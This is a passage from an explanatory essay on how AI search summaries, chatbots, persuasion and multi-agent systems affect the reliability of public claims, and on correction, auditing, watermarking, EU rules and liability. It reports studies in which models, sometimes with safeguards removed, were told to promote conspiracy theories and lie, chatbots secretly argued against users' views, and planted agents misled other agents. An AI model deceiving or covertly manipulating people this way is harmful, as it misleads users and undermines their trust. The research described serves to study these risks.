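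| News articles | Reporter and editor (J) | One or two steps (J) | Hours against hours (J) | Moderate (J) | Thousands to millions (J) |
| Official reports | An institution, often with no named reviewer (J) | Several steps (J) | Days against weeks (J) | High (J) | Few readers, but many hear the result (J) |
| Court filings | A lawyer or party with duties to the court (J) | One step to a judgment (J) | A minute or so to find each case (J) | Low from the opponent (J) | A handful of people (J) |
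| Public comments | Often unconfirmed (M) | Near, if the resident is real (J) | Minutes against seconds (J) | Grows with the number of letters (J) | A few officials (J) |
| Covert social media accounts | None that readers can find (J) | Unknown (J) | Hours against seconds (J) | Low for one, higher for many (J) | Varies widely (J) |
| Messages between AI agents | Whoever runs the agents (J) | Far, and hidden from the user (J) | Hours against seconds (J) | High when most agents agree (M) | Often a single user (J) |

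Two of the measured entries come from cases described earlier. Journalists sometimes needed hours to check one AI news answer, and when Southern California's air agency contacted 172 named commenters, only five replied.

AI search summaries are the best place to start checking claims aimed at the general public. They reach more people than the other channels, no individual wrote them, and readers rarely open the sources. Chatbot answers have similar weaknesses and are harder to audit, because two people who ask the same question may get different answers. When a decision rests on a single document, official reports are the first channel to check, because readers trust the name on the cover and errors can go uncorrected for months, as several consultancy cases showed.

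Court filings are fairly safe by most of the criteria, even though judges and opposing lawyers have found many invented references in them. A channel with many exposed errors may be safer than one with few, because a high count can mean that more people are checking. The people who run covert social media accounts are the hardest to hold accountable, but readers put little trust in strangers' posts until many of the posts seem to agree.

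### Search summaries and the sources nobody opens

Google shows people its AI Overviews whether or not they want them. Google says the feature has more than 2 billion users (cited in Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026). In a Pew Research Center survey in February, 60% of American adults said they read AI summaries in search results, 30% said they didn't, and 10% weren't sure (*A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*, 2026). People who can't tell whether they are reading an AI summary are unlikely to watch for its typical faults.

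Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded what 900 American adults did after 91,121 visits to Google search pages in March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% without one, and they ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with a summary and 16% without one.

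Many of these people probably wanted a simple fact and had no reason to click. The researchers also retrieved the search pages in April, after the month of browsing, so some participants may have seen a different summary or none. The 1% covers only the first three cited links, and records of ordinary browsing can't prove that the summaries caused the difference. But Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which the summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches without any click by 33%, while users were no more satisfied.

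Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026. They split the resulting summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. About 4.1% of all the claims conflicted with the cited page, and for another 7.0% the researchers' software found nothing on the subject. Some of the missing support may have been in text the software couldn't retrieve, so the 4.1% figure is more reliable.

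Even a modest error rate per claim matters when a summary makes many claims. If a summary contains ten and each has an 11% chance of lacking support, independently of the others, the chance that at least one lacks support is

1 − 0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.69

Errors probably cluster in some summaries, which would lower that figure. The EBU and BBC results for AI news answers aren't comparable, because the journalists judged whole answers and looked for a wider range of faults.

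The cited websites were, on average, more credible than the others on the first page of results, but their credibility had little to do with whether the claims matched them. A reader who recognises a respected hospital's name under a summary still doesn't know whether the hospital's page supports what the summary says. Nearly 30% of the cited sites did not appear on the first page of ordinary results, so a reader who skips the citations and scrolls down may never see the page behind a claim.

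Exposure also depends on how people search. Queries phrased as questions produced an AI summary 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other queries. Xu and colleagues suggest that less experienced searchers may be more likely to type a full question, and so could see more AI answers than experienced ones.

It is harder to say how far people trust the AI summaries, because someone who leaves without clicking a link may trust the summary, not care, or be short of time. Xu and colleagues mention a controlled experiment with mock search pages in which AI summaries changed people's attitudes and their support for policies, so the summaries evidently influence some readers. Nothing in these studies suggests that Google intends to mislead anyone.

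### Arguing back at a chatbot

Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Unlike a search summary, a chatbot lets users ask for evidence or object to an answer, but they seem to object less than they would to another person.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Participants in pilot studies had rated AI as harder to persuade, often because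 they thought it couldn't hold an opinion or had a fixed one, so people would have seen little point in arguing with it.

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes a 2025 study with a similar result. People saw chatbots as less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them than human sources, so they resisted unwelcome views less when a chatbot presented them. This could help people listen to opposing arguments, but it also means that people have more to gain from getting a chatbot to repeat their own account.

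Political campaigns have noticed this. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning American group that encourages people to run for office, says that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. His team has built its own system, so he has an interest in the idea. A candidate deceives nobody by publishing an accurate account of her record where chatbots will find it. But a voter may mistake the resulting answer for an independent assessment when most of it came from the candidate. The voter can find this out only by asking for the sources and opening them.

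### How far a conversation can move beliefs

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a model is better at correcting false beliefs than at spreading them. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for the theory or against it, and the participants rated their belief again. The version published in January 2026 reported three experiments with 2,724 people, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o. These were the average changes in belief, in points:

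| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the model increased belief in the theories about as effectively as it reduced belief in them. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false, so arguing for the truth gave the model no clear advantage. Participants also rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one.

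Telling the model to be accurate reduced the share of false claims it made for the theories from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about one conversation in seven, it didn't argue for the theory at all and often ended up arguing against it. The same kind of instruction backfired when Peters and Chin-Yee used it for scientific summaries, which suggests that an instruction needs testing on the task people will use it for.

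Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theories rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. The model could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, much as the ministry's notice leaves out the kidney patients.

A fourth experiment, added later, used models from four developers and brought the total to 3,996 people. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points, so developers can evidently train a model to resist such instructions. People were more careful about what they would post than about what they believed. Conversations promoting a theory raised the share willing to post in its favour by at most 9 points with any model, while conversations against one lowered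 it by 24 points.

The researchers told the models to promote the theories and, except in the accuracy test, allowed them to lie. The experiments therefore show what a model can do when instructed, but not how often chatbots promote such theories unprompted. The researchers told participants the truth afterwards, and a second conversation correcting the false claims brought average belief below its starting point.

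Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with skilled human persuaders in conversations about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, researched them in advance and could win cash prizes. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. In a separate test, a model and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the model raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

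The models' advantage in the policy conversations seems to have come from how much information they supplied. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited models to roughly human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims per conversation also dropped, from about 37 to 12.

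A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims would average one every 23 seconds. Nobody can check claims that fast, and the share that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. The total number of claims also predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate ones did. That comparison rests on averages from only 13 groups of conversations, so it can't prove that false claims persuade as well as true ones, but it is still a good reason to save a transcript and check the most important claims afterwards.

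When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, and it is much harder to get voters to have one. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no evidence of comparable persuasion outside studies.

Experimental results also differ on how much the conversation itself adds. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that interacting with a model was not much more persuasive than reading a single generic message from one. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in which models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

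### Hidden influence is not always stronger

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found a much larger effect from open persuasion than from hidden persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

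Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure of attitudes, the open conversation had about ten times the effect of the hidden argument (0.36 standard deviations compared with 0.034).

The most likely explanation is that the secretly persuasive chatbot had fewer chances to argue, since it could do so only when its user raised the subject, and most people seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy. In the open conversation, the model could present its whole case to someone who was paying attention. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a hidden argument is less persuasive than an open one of the same length. But it is evidence against assuming that hidden influence is strongest, because in ordinary use the secrecy didn't make up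 for the lack of attention.

Hiding that an AI wrote a message may add little to its persuasive effect, even when the arguments are the same. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that warning people that an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories. The effect was much smaller only when the model had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which policy messages changed people's views by almost 10 points. Labeling the author as an AI rather than a human expert made no difference, even though most participants believed the label.

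Hidden influence can still matter because it can reach so many people. A shift of 1 percentage point among 10 million users would change the answers of 100,000 people, and a company could attempt it without making anyone read an argument. Secretly instructing a chatbot to argue for one side would also deceive its users, even if it didn't change their minds. But an editor who looks only for secret campaigns could miss a misleading argument from an advocate who is open about his aims.

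### Persuasion and borrowed credibility

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation avoids that process by deceiving them. With borrowed credibility, readers accept a claim without any argument because somebody they trust appears to have checked it.

The ministry's notice contains one sentence about the drug and no reasons to believe it. The pharmacist accepts the claim because it carries the ministry's imprint. She probably had no opinion about the drug before she read the notice, so she wouldn't say she had changed her mind. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, participants talked to a stranger without knowing whether it was a person or a model. The stranger couldn't rely on an institution's reputation and had to persuade them through the messages themselves.

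An official therefore can't use persuasion experiments to learn how much trust an imprint, a court stamp or a top search ranking adds to a claim. A model that persuades poorly could still write a notice that thousands of people believe. Persuasiveness isn't a sign that a claim is false either, since the models in Costello and colleagues' experiments were just as able to talk people out of conspiracy theories as into them.

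The two kinds of influence also call for different checks. A checker reading a long argument should test the facts its conclusion most depends on and look for what the writer left out. When a trusted body states something without giving an argument, she should find out who checked the statement and what they read. A chatbot's answer may need both checks, because it can present a one-sided argument in the neutral tone of a reference book.

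### When a writing assistant changes the writer's mind

The reader of a personal message normally knows the sender, can question her and can hold her to what she wrote. But a writing assistant can change what the sender believes as well as how she says it. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which about 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards.

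The experiment used an older model and a single topic, so the effect's size may differ with today's assistants. The researchers introduced the slant deliberately, but an everyday assistant could have one that nobody intended. If a colleague's assistant suggests "it really gets patients home faster" while she is writing to the pharmacist about the drug, she may accept the phrase and come to believe it. She would then sincerely say that the message expresses her view if asked, so the pharmacist will learn more by asking what she has seen or read that supports it.

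Campaign texts can look like personal messages even when the recipient doesn't know the sender. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that American campaigns are experimenting with AI texting to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. A campaign can do this without deceiving anyone if it says that software is writing the texts. However friendly a text sounds, voters should treat it as a claim by the campaign and ask the campaign for its source.

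### Confident peers among AI agents

AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks with some independence, can consult one another before answering a person. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, tested how well one agent judges the advice of others. The deciding agent received a question with a known correct answer, and opinions and reasons from five other agents. The researchers secretly told some of the five to argue for a wrong answer.

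Five honest advisers usually left the deciding agent's accuracy unchanged or improved it slightly. Most models coped with one or two misleading advisers, but their accuracy fell steeply once three of the five argued for the wrong answer. When all five did, one model was right less than 10% of the time. Misleading advisers did more damage when they used more capable models or wrote longer arguments, and appeals to expertise or logic sometimes added to the effect. A model trained to reason through problems step by step had a similar weakness.

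These were mostly small or older models, but some newer ones can influence one another too. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), the results depend heavily on the setting. Claude Opus 4.6 had a large persuasive effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one setting and none in another. An organisation therefore can't assume a group of agents is safe just because the same models performed well on a different task.

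Ko and colleagues planted the false advice in their experiment, but agents can also agree on a mistake that nobody planned. If all five use the same model, they may share its gaps and errors. Their agreement then adds little evidence beyond the first answer, just as five pages that copy one hospital's report add little to that report. The user typically sees only the final answer, which may sound more certain because several agents agreed on it. She can ask whoever runs the system which documents the agents opened, and count those instead of the agents.

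## Correcting the record and preventing repeats

Suppose the pharmacist opens the report of the invented drug trial and sees that the ministry's notice left out the kidney patients. She can now protect her own patients, but everyone else who read the notice still believes it. Correcting the record takes five steps:

1. Name the support that failed: testimony, inference, certification or tacit trust.
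2. Ask the answerable speaker to defend the claim or withdraw it.
3. Tell the people who relied on it.
4. Correct the copies.
5. Decide whether the speaker's later claims need more checking.

The testimony is sound, because ward staff recorded the right dates. The inference from 240 inpatients to "older patients" failed, and so did the certification, because the official never opened the trial report. The ministry therefore needs to correct its sentence, which doesn't require a new trial, and to have somebody read the sources next time.

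The pharmacist's message can be short: "Your notice says the drug shortens stays in older patients. The trial found no benefit in 60 patients with kidney disease. Do you have other evidence for them? If not, please amend the notice." This accuses nobody of deception and lets the ministry produce a second trial if it has one. A reply such as "we take accuracy seriously" would neither defend nor withdraw the claim, and she should treat it as unsupported until the ministry does one or the other.

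Quietly changing the web page would leave most readers misled, because they have no reason to look at it again. The ministry should write to everyone who received the notice and say what has changed and for which patients. It can also write to the publishers of the newsletters and search summaries that repeated the claim, and keep the corrected notice at the old address so that existing links lead to the new wording.

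How closely to watch the ministry afterwards depends on the cause. If one official was in a hurry, it may be enough to check his next few notices. If somebody knowingly cut the kidney result, that person's earlier work needs checking too. But a short run of clean notices proves little. If 20% of an office's notices contained a serious error, ten in a row would still be clean about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If 6% did, that would happen about 54% of the time.

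### Auditing a chain of claims

Finding the failed support is harder when a claim has passed through a dozen people and programs. In their 2026 paper, Moldoveanu and Baum outline a way to audit such chains and redress breaches of trust. It combines epistemic networks, which map who knows what and who knows what other people know, with an inferentialist account of meaning, which explains a claim by what would support it and what follows from it. An auditor with such a map could list each speaker's commitments next to her support for them. The auditor could then look for the link where the commitments exceed the support, which in the drug example is the AI-written summary.

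The breaches they want to redress occur when somebody makes the chain harder for others to audit, which is a different fault from saying something false. A ministry that deleted the summary and prompt behind its notice would have made the notice impossible to audit, even if the sentence later proved true. Keeping drafts and prompts also helps people tell deception from carelessness, as the surviving prompt did in the case of the English victim statement.

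In 2021, Moldoveanu and Baum proposed that social platforms make trust agreements explicit by letting users mark some connections as trusted and by stating what that requires. They also proposed making breaches discoverable. For example, if a member of a trusted group passed the group's shared information to an outsider, the whole group would learn of it. They reasoned that people in very large groups are tempted to enjoy others' trust without honouring it.

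Their example of a breach is a leak, but both ideas also work well for misleading claims. A ministry could promise to report every group of patients in which a trial found no benefit. If it didn't mention patients with kidney disease, a pharmacist could then infer that they weren't one of those groups, and leaving out such a group would break a written promise instead of an unspoken expectation. To help people discover breaches, the ministry could send subscribers the old and new wording whenever it changed a notice. A promise can still be too narrow, since an official could keep this one without disclosing who paid for the trial.

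The same paper explains why sending a correction may not be enough. The sender of an email doesn't know that the recipient has read it until she replies, and the author of a public post may never learn who saw it. When patients could come to harm, the ministry should ask hospitals to confirm that they have read the correction, and phone those that don't. Moldoveanu and Baum suggest that platforms could show authors everyone who has viewed their posts. That would make corrections easier to deliver, but patients may not want the ministry to know that they have been reading about kidney disease.

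### Records that AI agents would keep

Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research apply similar ideas to AI agents that gather and produce knowledge. They argue that a trustworthy agent needs demonstrable competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour, which means being truthful, humble about the limits of its knowledge and ready to revise. Competence includes telling established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and keeping related answers consistent when something changes. For instance, an agent that learns there is a new pope should also update what it says about the Catholic Church's views. By the same standard, an agent that learned of the kidney result should revise its advice on hospital beds as well as its summary of the trial.

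Falsifiability matters most for correction. An agent should be able to supply an audit trail showing the evidence behind a conclusion, the tools it used, how it vetted its sources and how much weight it gave to conflicting ones. It should also state when the conclusion would no longer hold, such as when a patient taking the drug has kidney disease.

A model can give a plausible account of its reasoning that doesn't match how it reached the answer, and Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that current reasoning traces have this fault. An auditor should therefore rely more on the documents in the trail, which she can open, than on the model's account of them. People may also ignore long explanations, or trust an answer more simply because it comes with an explanation, much as some readers trust citations they never check.

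The proposal also covers exchanges between agents. Each agent would carry a secure credential identifying its owner, its model version and its main training data. When one agent questioned another, a permanent log would record the exact query, its purpose, the reply and the sources behind it. If two agents disagreed, a third could examine both logs and record its own decision. These records would help a person trace how a mistake happened, but the third agent's decision would add little if all three ran the same model and shared its errors.

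Marchal and colleagues suggest public logs of significant model updates and retractions of demonstrably false outputs as forms of redress. A chatbot's correction now generally stays in one conversation, so a public retraction would reach people who would not otherwise see it. They also propose "knowledge sanctuaries", which are protected, human-vetted reference collections that libraries and universities would maintain. These recommendations are untested, and Google would be among the companies that had to carry them out.

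### The reliance certificate

Sometimes a model recommends one option over another and nobody has a right answer to compare it with. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a reliance certificate for such cases. The certificate estimates how widely a recommendation holds by repeating the question, then changing it in three ways, and checking whether the recommendation changes. The table applies these four tiers of tests to a choice between the invented drug and usual care.

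| Tier | What the tester changes | Example | Result if the answer first flips here |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing; the tester repeats the question | Which is better for shortening stays in inpatients over 65? | No Warrant |
| T1 | The wording, but not the decision | The same question with the two options swapped | No Warrant |
| T2 | The case becomes narrower | Inpatients over 65 with kidney disease | Conditional Warrant |
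| T3 | The case becomes broader, or shifts to a related one | All adult inpatients | Basic Warrant |

A recommendation that never flips is rated Strong Warrant. A model with good knowledge of the trial should get Conditional Warrant here, and the pharmacist could use the question that made it flip to decide what to ask about her patient. This is more useful than a confidence score, which doesn't show her where the advice stops applying.

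Vardi and Sedoc tried the certificate with seven models on 100 everyday choices. Depending on the model, 25 to 81 of the recommendations had No Warrant. They also had 63 people answer the same questions. For six of the models, people agreed with one another more often on questions where the model's advice had stronger warrant, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.59. Stated confidence could be a poor guide. Two models stated 100% confidence when asked whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but their answers flipped when the tester just repeated the question.

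In another test, experts assigned 40 questions to the four categories in advance. Six models' certificates matched the experts' category for 30% to 60% of the questions. Where the experts had also named a better option, every recommendation rated above No Warrant matched their choice.

The certificate measures how steady an answer is, not whether it's true. Vardi and Sedoc warn that a "stubborn" model could earn Strong Warrant for everything. A model that had read only the ministry's notice might recommend the drug for kidney patients too, and its ignorance would look like wide support. Agreement among people doesn't settle the truth either. People split almost evenly on whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, though two models earned Strong Warrant on that question.

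Passing also depends on how many questions the tester asks. Vardi and Sedoc used ten repeats, and a model that flips 5% of the time has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of giving the same answer all ten times. The certificate is therefore best for deciding which recommendations a person should review and what to look into. So far it covers only choices between two options.

### Why somebody must understand the reasons

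Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that officials would still need to understand a tool's output, however reliable the tool was. Hila accepts that people have to take most knowledge on trust. A commuter crosses a bridge without studying structural engineering, and the engineer uses equations that somebody else proved. But this works only because some people in each field understand the reasons well enough to test and improve the standards. If those people hand their reasoning to a model, the bridge may stand for now, but fewer people will be able to tell when the standards need to change.

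Hila concludes that people have a duty to apply the reasons themselves in the areas they are responsible for, and to keep assessing the reliability of their sources in other areas. As remedies, Hila proposes guidelines for individuals, norms within institutions and, where necessary, binding rules.

People can reasonably rely on a thermometer without understanding it while its readings are right, but reliability alone doesn't help anyone repair a mistake. Suppose the official knows that his summarising tool is right 95% of the time. When the pharmacist asks about kidney disease, the official can't tell from that figure whether this summary is among the 5% that are wrong, or which sentence to change. He has to open the trial report and understand what it found.

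Hila's wider fear that knowledge will decline as people stop reasoning for themselves is a prediction, not a measured result. It rests partly on a contestable view from 2024 that models only pass on what people have already worked out. The practical conclusion doesn't depend on that view, because somebody at the ministry still has to defend the notice however well a model reasons. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It warns that generated answers make evaluation easier to skip, and calls for institutions in which people can demand reasons and take responsibility for their errors.

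### Watermarks, credentials and labels

Some remedies record where a text or image came from. To watermark text, a company has its model favour certain words in a pattern that only software with the right key can detect. In a simple scheme, half of all words might count as favoured, and the model might pick them 70% of the time. An ordinary 200-word text would then contain about 100 favoured words, give or take 7, while a watermarked one would contain about 140, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. But a claim like "The drug shortens hospital stays in older patients" has only eight words. It wouldn't be unusual for six of them to be favoured by chance, so a detector couldn't tell whether the model wrote it. Rewriting a longer text also weakens the pattern.

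Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic has explained how it will mark text from its Claude models, and that experts reject claims that watermarks make the writing worse. Even a perfect watermark would not show whether a text can be trusted. Marchal and colleagues point out that watermarking systems can't deal with AI content that carries no mark, and that people can mislead without AI, for example by using a real photograph out of context. AI content can also be trustworthy. The ministry's notice could carry the same watermark whether it was a careful translation or a summary nobody had read.

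Content credentials are records attached to a file that state who made it, with which tool and with what later changes. A cryptographic signature protects the record, so altering the file without signing it again breaks the match between the two. A signature from the bank or accountant would have helped the US Department of Veterans Affairs with the manipulated financial statements by exposing later changes. Signatures also help readers find the speaker who is answerable for a claim. But they can't show that the signer checked anything, so a false notice can carry a valid signature. The record is also lost when somebody copies the words into a new document. Marchal and colleagues note that tracking authorship carries privacy risks too, because others could use the records for surveillance.

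In the experiment described earlier, labeling policy messages "AI-generated" didn't make them less persuasive, although such labels are meant to make readers more careful. The experiment tested arguments, so it doesn't show how a label affects belief in a factual notice or trust in its named author. A label such as "drafted with AI; our chief pharmacist compared it with the full trial report" would tell readers more, because it also explains how the draft was checked.

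### What European law now requires

The European Union has made some marking compulsory. Article 50 of its AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to mark generated content in a form that software can detect. Organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-written text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, must say so. Daws (2026), in *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*, reported on 3 August that these duties had taken effect for both providers and users of AI systems. Penalties for high-risk systems were still on hold, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*

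Reports disagree about when the marking duties began, but on either date they now apply. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives 2 December 2026 as the start of the marking duties. This later date probably marks the end of a transition period for systems already on sale. In June, members of the European Parliament approved measures to simplify compliance while keeping the law's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

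The duty to disclose AI-written public information doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. This exception is sensible because it rewards publishers for making someone answerable for the text. But it doesn't define how thorough the review must be. If the invented ministry were in the EU, it might argue that its official had reviewed the notice by reading the summary, although he never opened the trial report. Readers would then have neither a label nor a correct account of the drug. A regulator could close much of this gap by asking what the reviewer read.

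### Fines, refunds and liability

Penalties can give people a reason to be more careful, but the available figures don't show that they reduce repeats. Charlotin's count of new court cases fell during 2026 while courts were fining lawyers and striking out claims, but he credits better AI tools for the decline. Researchers could test whether fines also helped by comparing the later filings of fined lawyers with those of similar lawyers who were only warned.

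A fine may have little effect on its own, because skipping the check can save a lawyer more than the fine costs on average. Suppose checking a brief takes five hours that a lawyer could bill at $300 each, or $1,500 in total. If one careless brief in ten is discovered, a $2,500 fine, the amount Rollo had to pay in Delaware, costs an average of only $250 per careless brief. Checking would become the cheaper choice if the fine exceeded $15,000, the chance of discovery rose to 70%, or a lookup tool cut the cost of checking to $100. This calculation leaves out reputation and professional conscience, which probably matter more to most lawyers than the fine. Even so, courts may achieve more by making checks cheap and routine than by raising penalties.

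Courts should also consider what a lawyer does after somebody points out the error. If courts punish a prompt, complete withdrawal as heavily as a cover-up, lawyers have a reason to hide their mistakes. The US federal prosecutor who misled a court about the source of his fabricated quotations committed a worse wrong than the one he was hiding, and deserved a heavier penalty. Rollo's corrected brief, which removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements, shows why the withdrawal must be complete.

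Refunds have a mixed record too. Deloitte agreed in 2025 to repay part of its fee for the Australian federal report with invented references, yet its faulty report for Western Australia appeared about a year later. This doesn't show that refunds never work, since it is only one firm's history and different staff may have written the two reports. But a refund compensates only the client, and everyone else needs a public correction. A government contract could require one and name the person who will check the references.

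Companies have had little success in denying responsibility for what their chatbots say. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found negligent misrepresentation rather than deception, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. In 2026 the Munich court took a similar view of Google's AI summaries and also issued an injunction meant to stop the false claims.

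These rulings put responsibility where it can do the most good, on the company that can change the system. But few misled people will bring a case. Someone who loses a few hundred dollars may not think it worth the trouble, and someone who never finds out that an answer was wrong can't complain. The Munich publishers sued because the summaries had damaged their own reputations, so their case didn't depend on a misled reader discovering the mistake.

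### The case against general suspicion

Levy (2022), in *In Trust We Trust*, argues that trusting less in general because claims can fail in so many ways would do more harm than good. He considers two deliberate deceptions. In 2017 and 2018, three authors sent 20 hoax papers to academic journals, which accepted seven. In 2020, a neuroscientist announced on Twitter that an anthropology professor had died of COVID-19, then admitted she had invented the professor. Some of the people she deceived said they should have known, but Levy thinks they had behaved reasonably.

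Levy begins with how much people learn from one another. The paper reporting the detection of the Higgs boson had more than 5,000 authors, and no one could have verified the work of all the others. People watch for signs of dishonesty or incompetence mostly without thinking about it, and question a speaker only when something seems wrong. Levy argues that it is very hard to become just slightly more suspicious on purpose, because most evidence about a person's honesty is ambiguous. Once someone starts looking for dishonesty, friendliness can seem manipulative and a memory lapse can seem like a lie. Each apparent sign makes the next easier to find, so mild caution tends to grow into distrust.

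A suspicious person would therefore reject many honest speakers to catch a few frauds, and would miss what the honest ones could have taught her. This would most harm people whom others already believe too little because of prejudice. Levy considers the objection that trusting people invite more fraud. He replies that people's automatic watchfulness adjusts as they encounter deception, and that healthy networks have many ways of exposing it.

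That reply is weaker for AI-written claims. People can learn from deception only if they discover it, and the pharmacist might never have learned about the kidney patients. Automatic watchfulness also relies on cues such as hesitation and clumsy wording, which a model's prose may lack. Levy limits his advice to networks that work well, and accepts that trusting by default would stop being worthwhile if fraud became common enough.

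Targeted checking avoids much of the harm Levy describes, because it examines the support for a claim instead of the speaker's character. Asking which patients a trial covered doesn't imply that anyone is lying, and the trial report is a much better place to find the answer than someone's tone of voice. Nurses who double-check every dose of a dangerous drug don't insult one another, because the rule applies to everybody, whereas Levy says that parents who install cameras to watch a friend looking after their children don't really trust her. A health service could compare every notice about treatment with its source, along with a random sample of its other notices.

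Even occasional checks can have a large effect. Gutiérrez (2025), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, models people and language models passing statements to one another, and finds that giving each false claim even a small chance of outside review shifts the whole system towards truth. A simpler calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that each month 2% of the true claims in circulation become distorted, and speakers correct 8% of the false ones themselves. The share of false claims settles at

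2 ÷ (2 + 8) = 20%

If outside checkers catch and correct another 10% of the false claims each month, it settles at

2 ÷ (2 + 8 + 10) = 10%

Both are models rather than measurements, and they assume that finding an error leads to a correction. The random sample also matters for fairness. If checkers examined only claims they found doubtful, they would mostly check speakers they already distrusted and would seldom check a notice as unremarkable as the ministry's.
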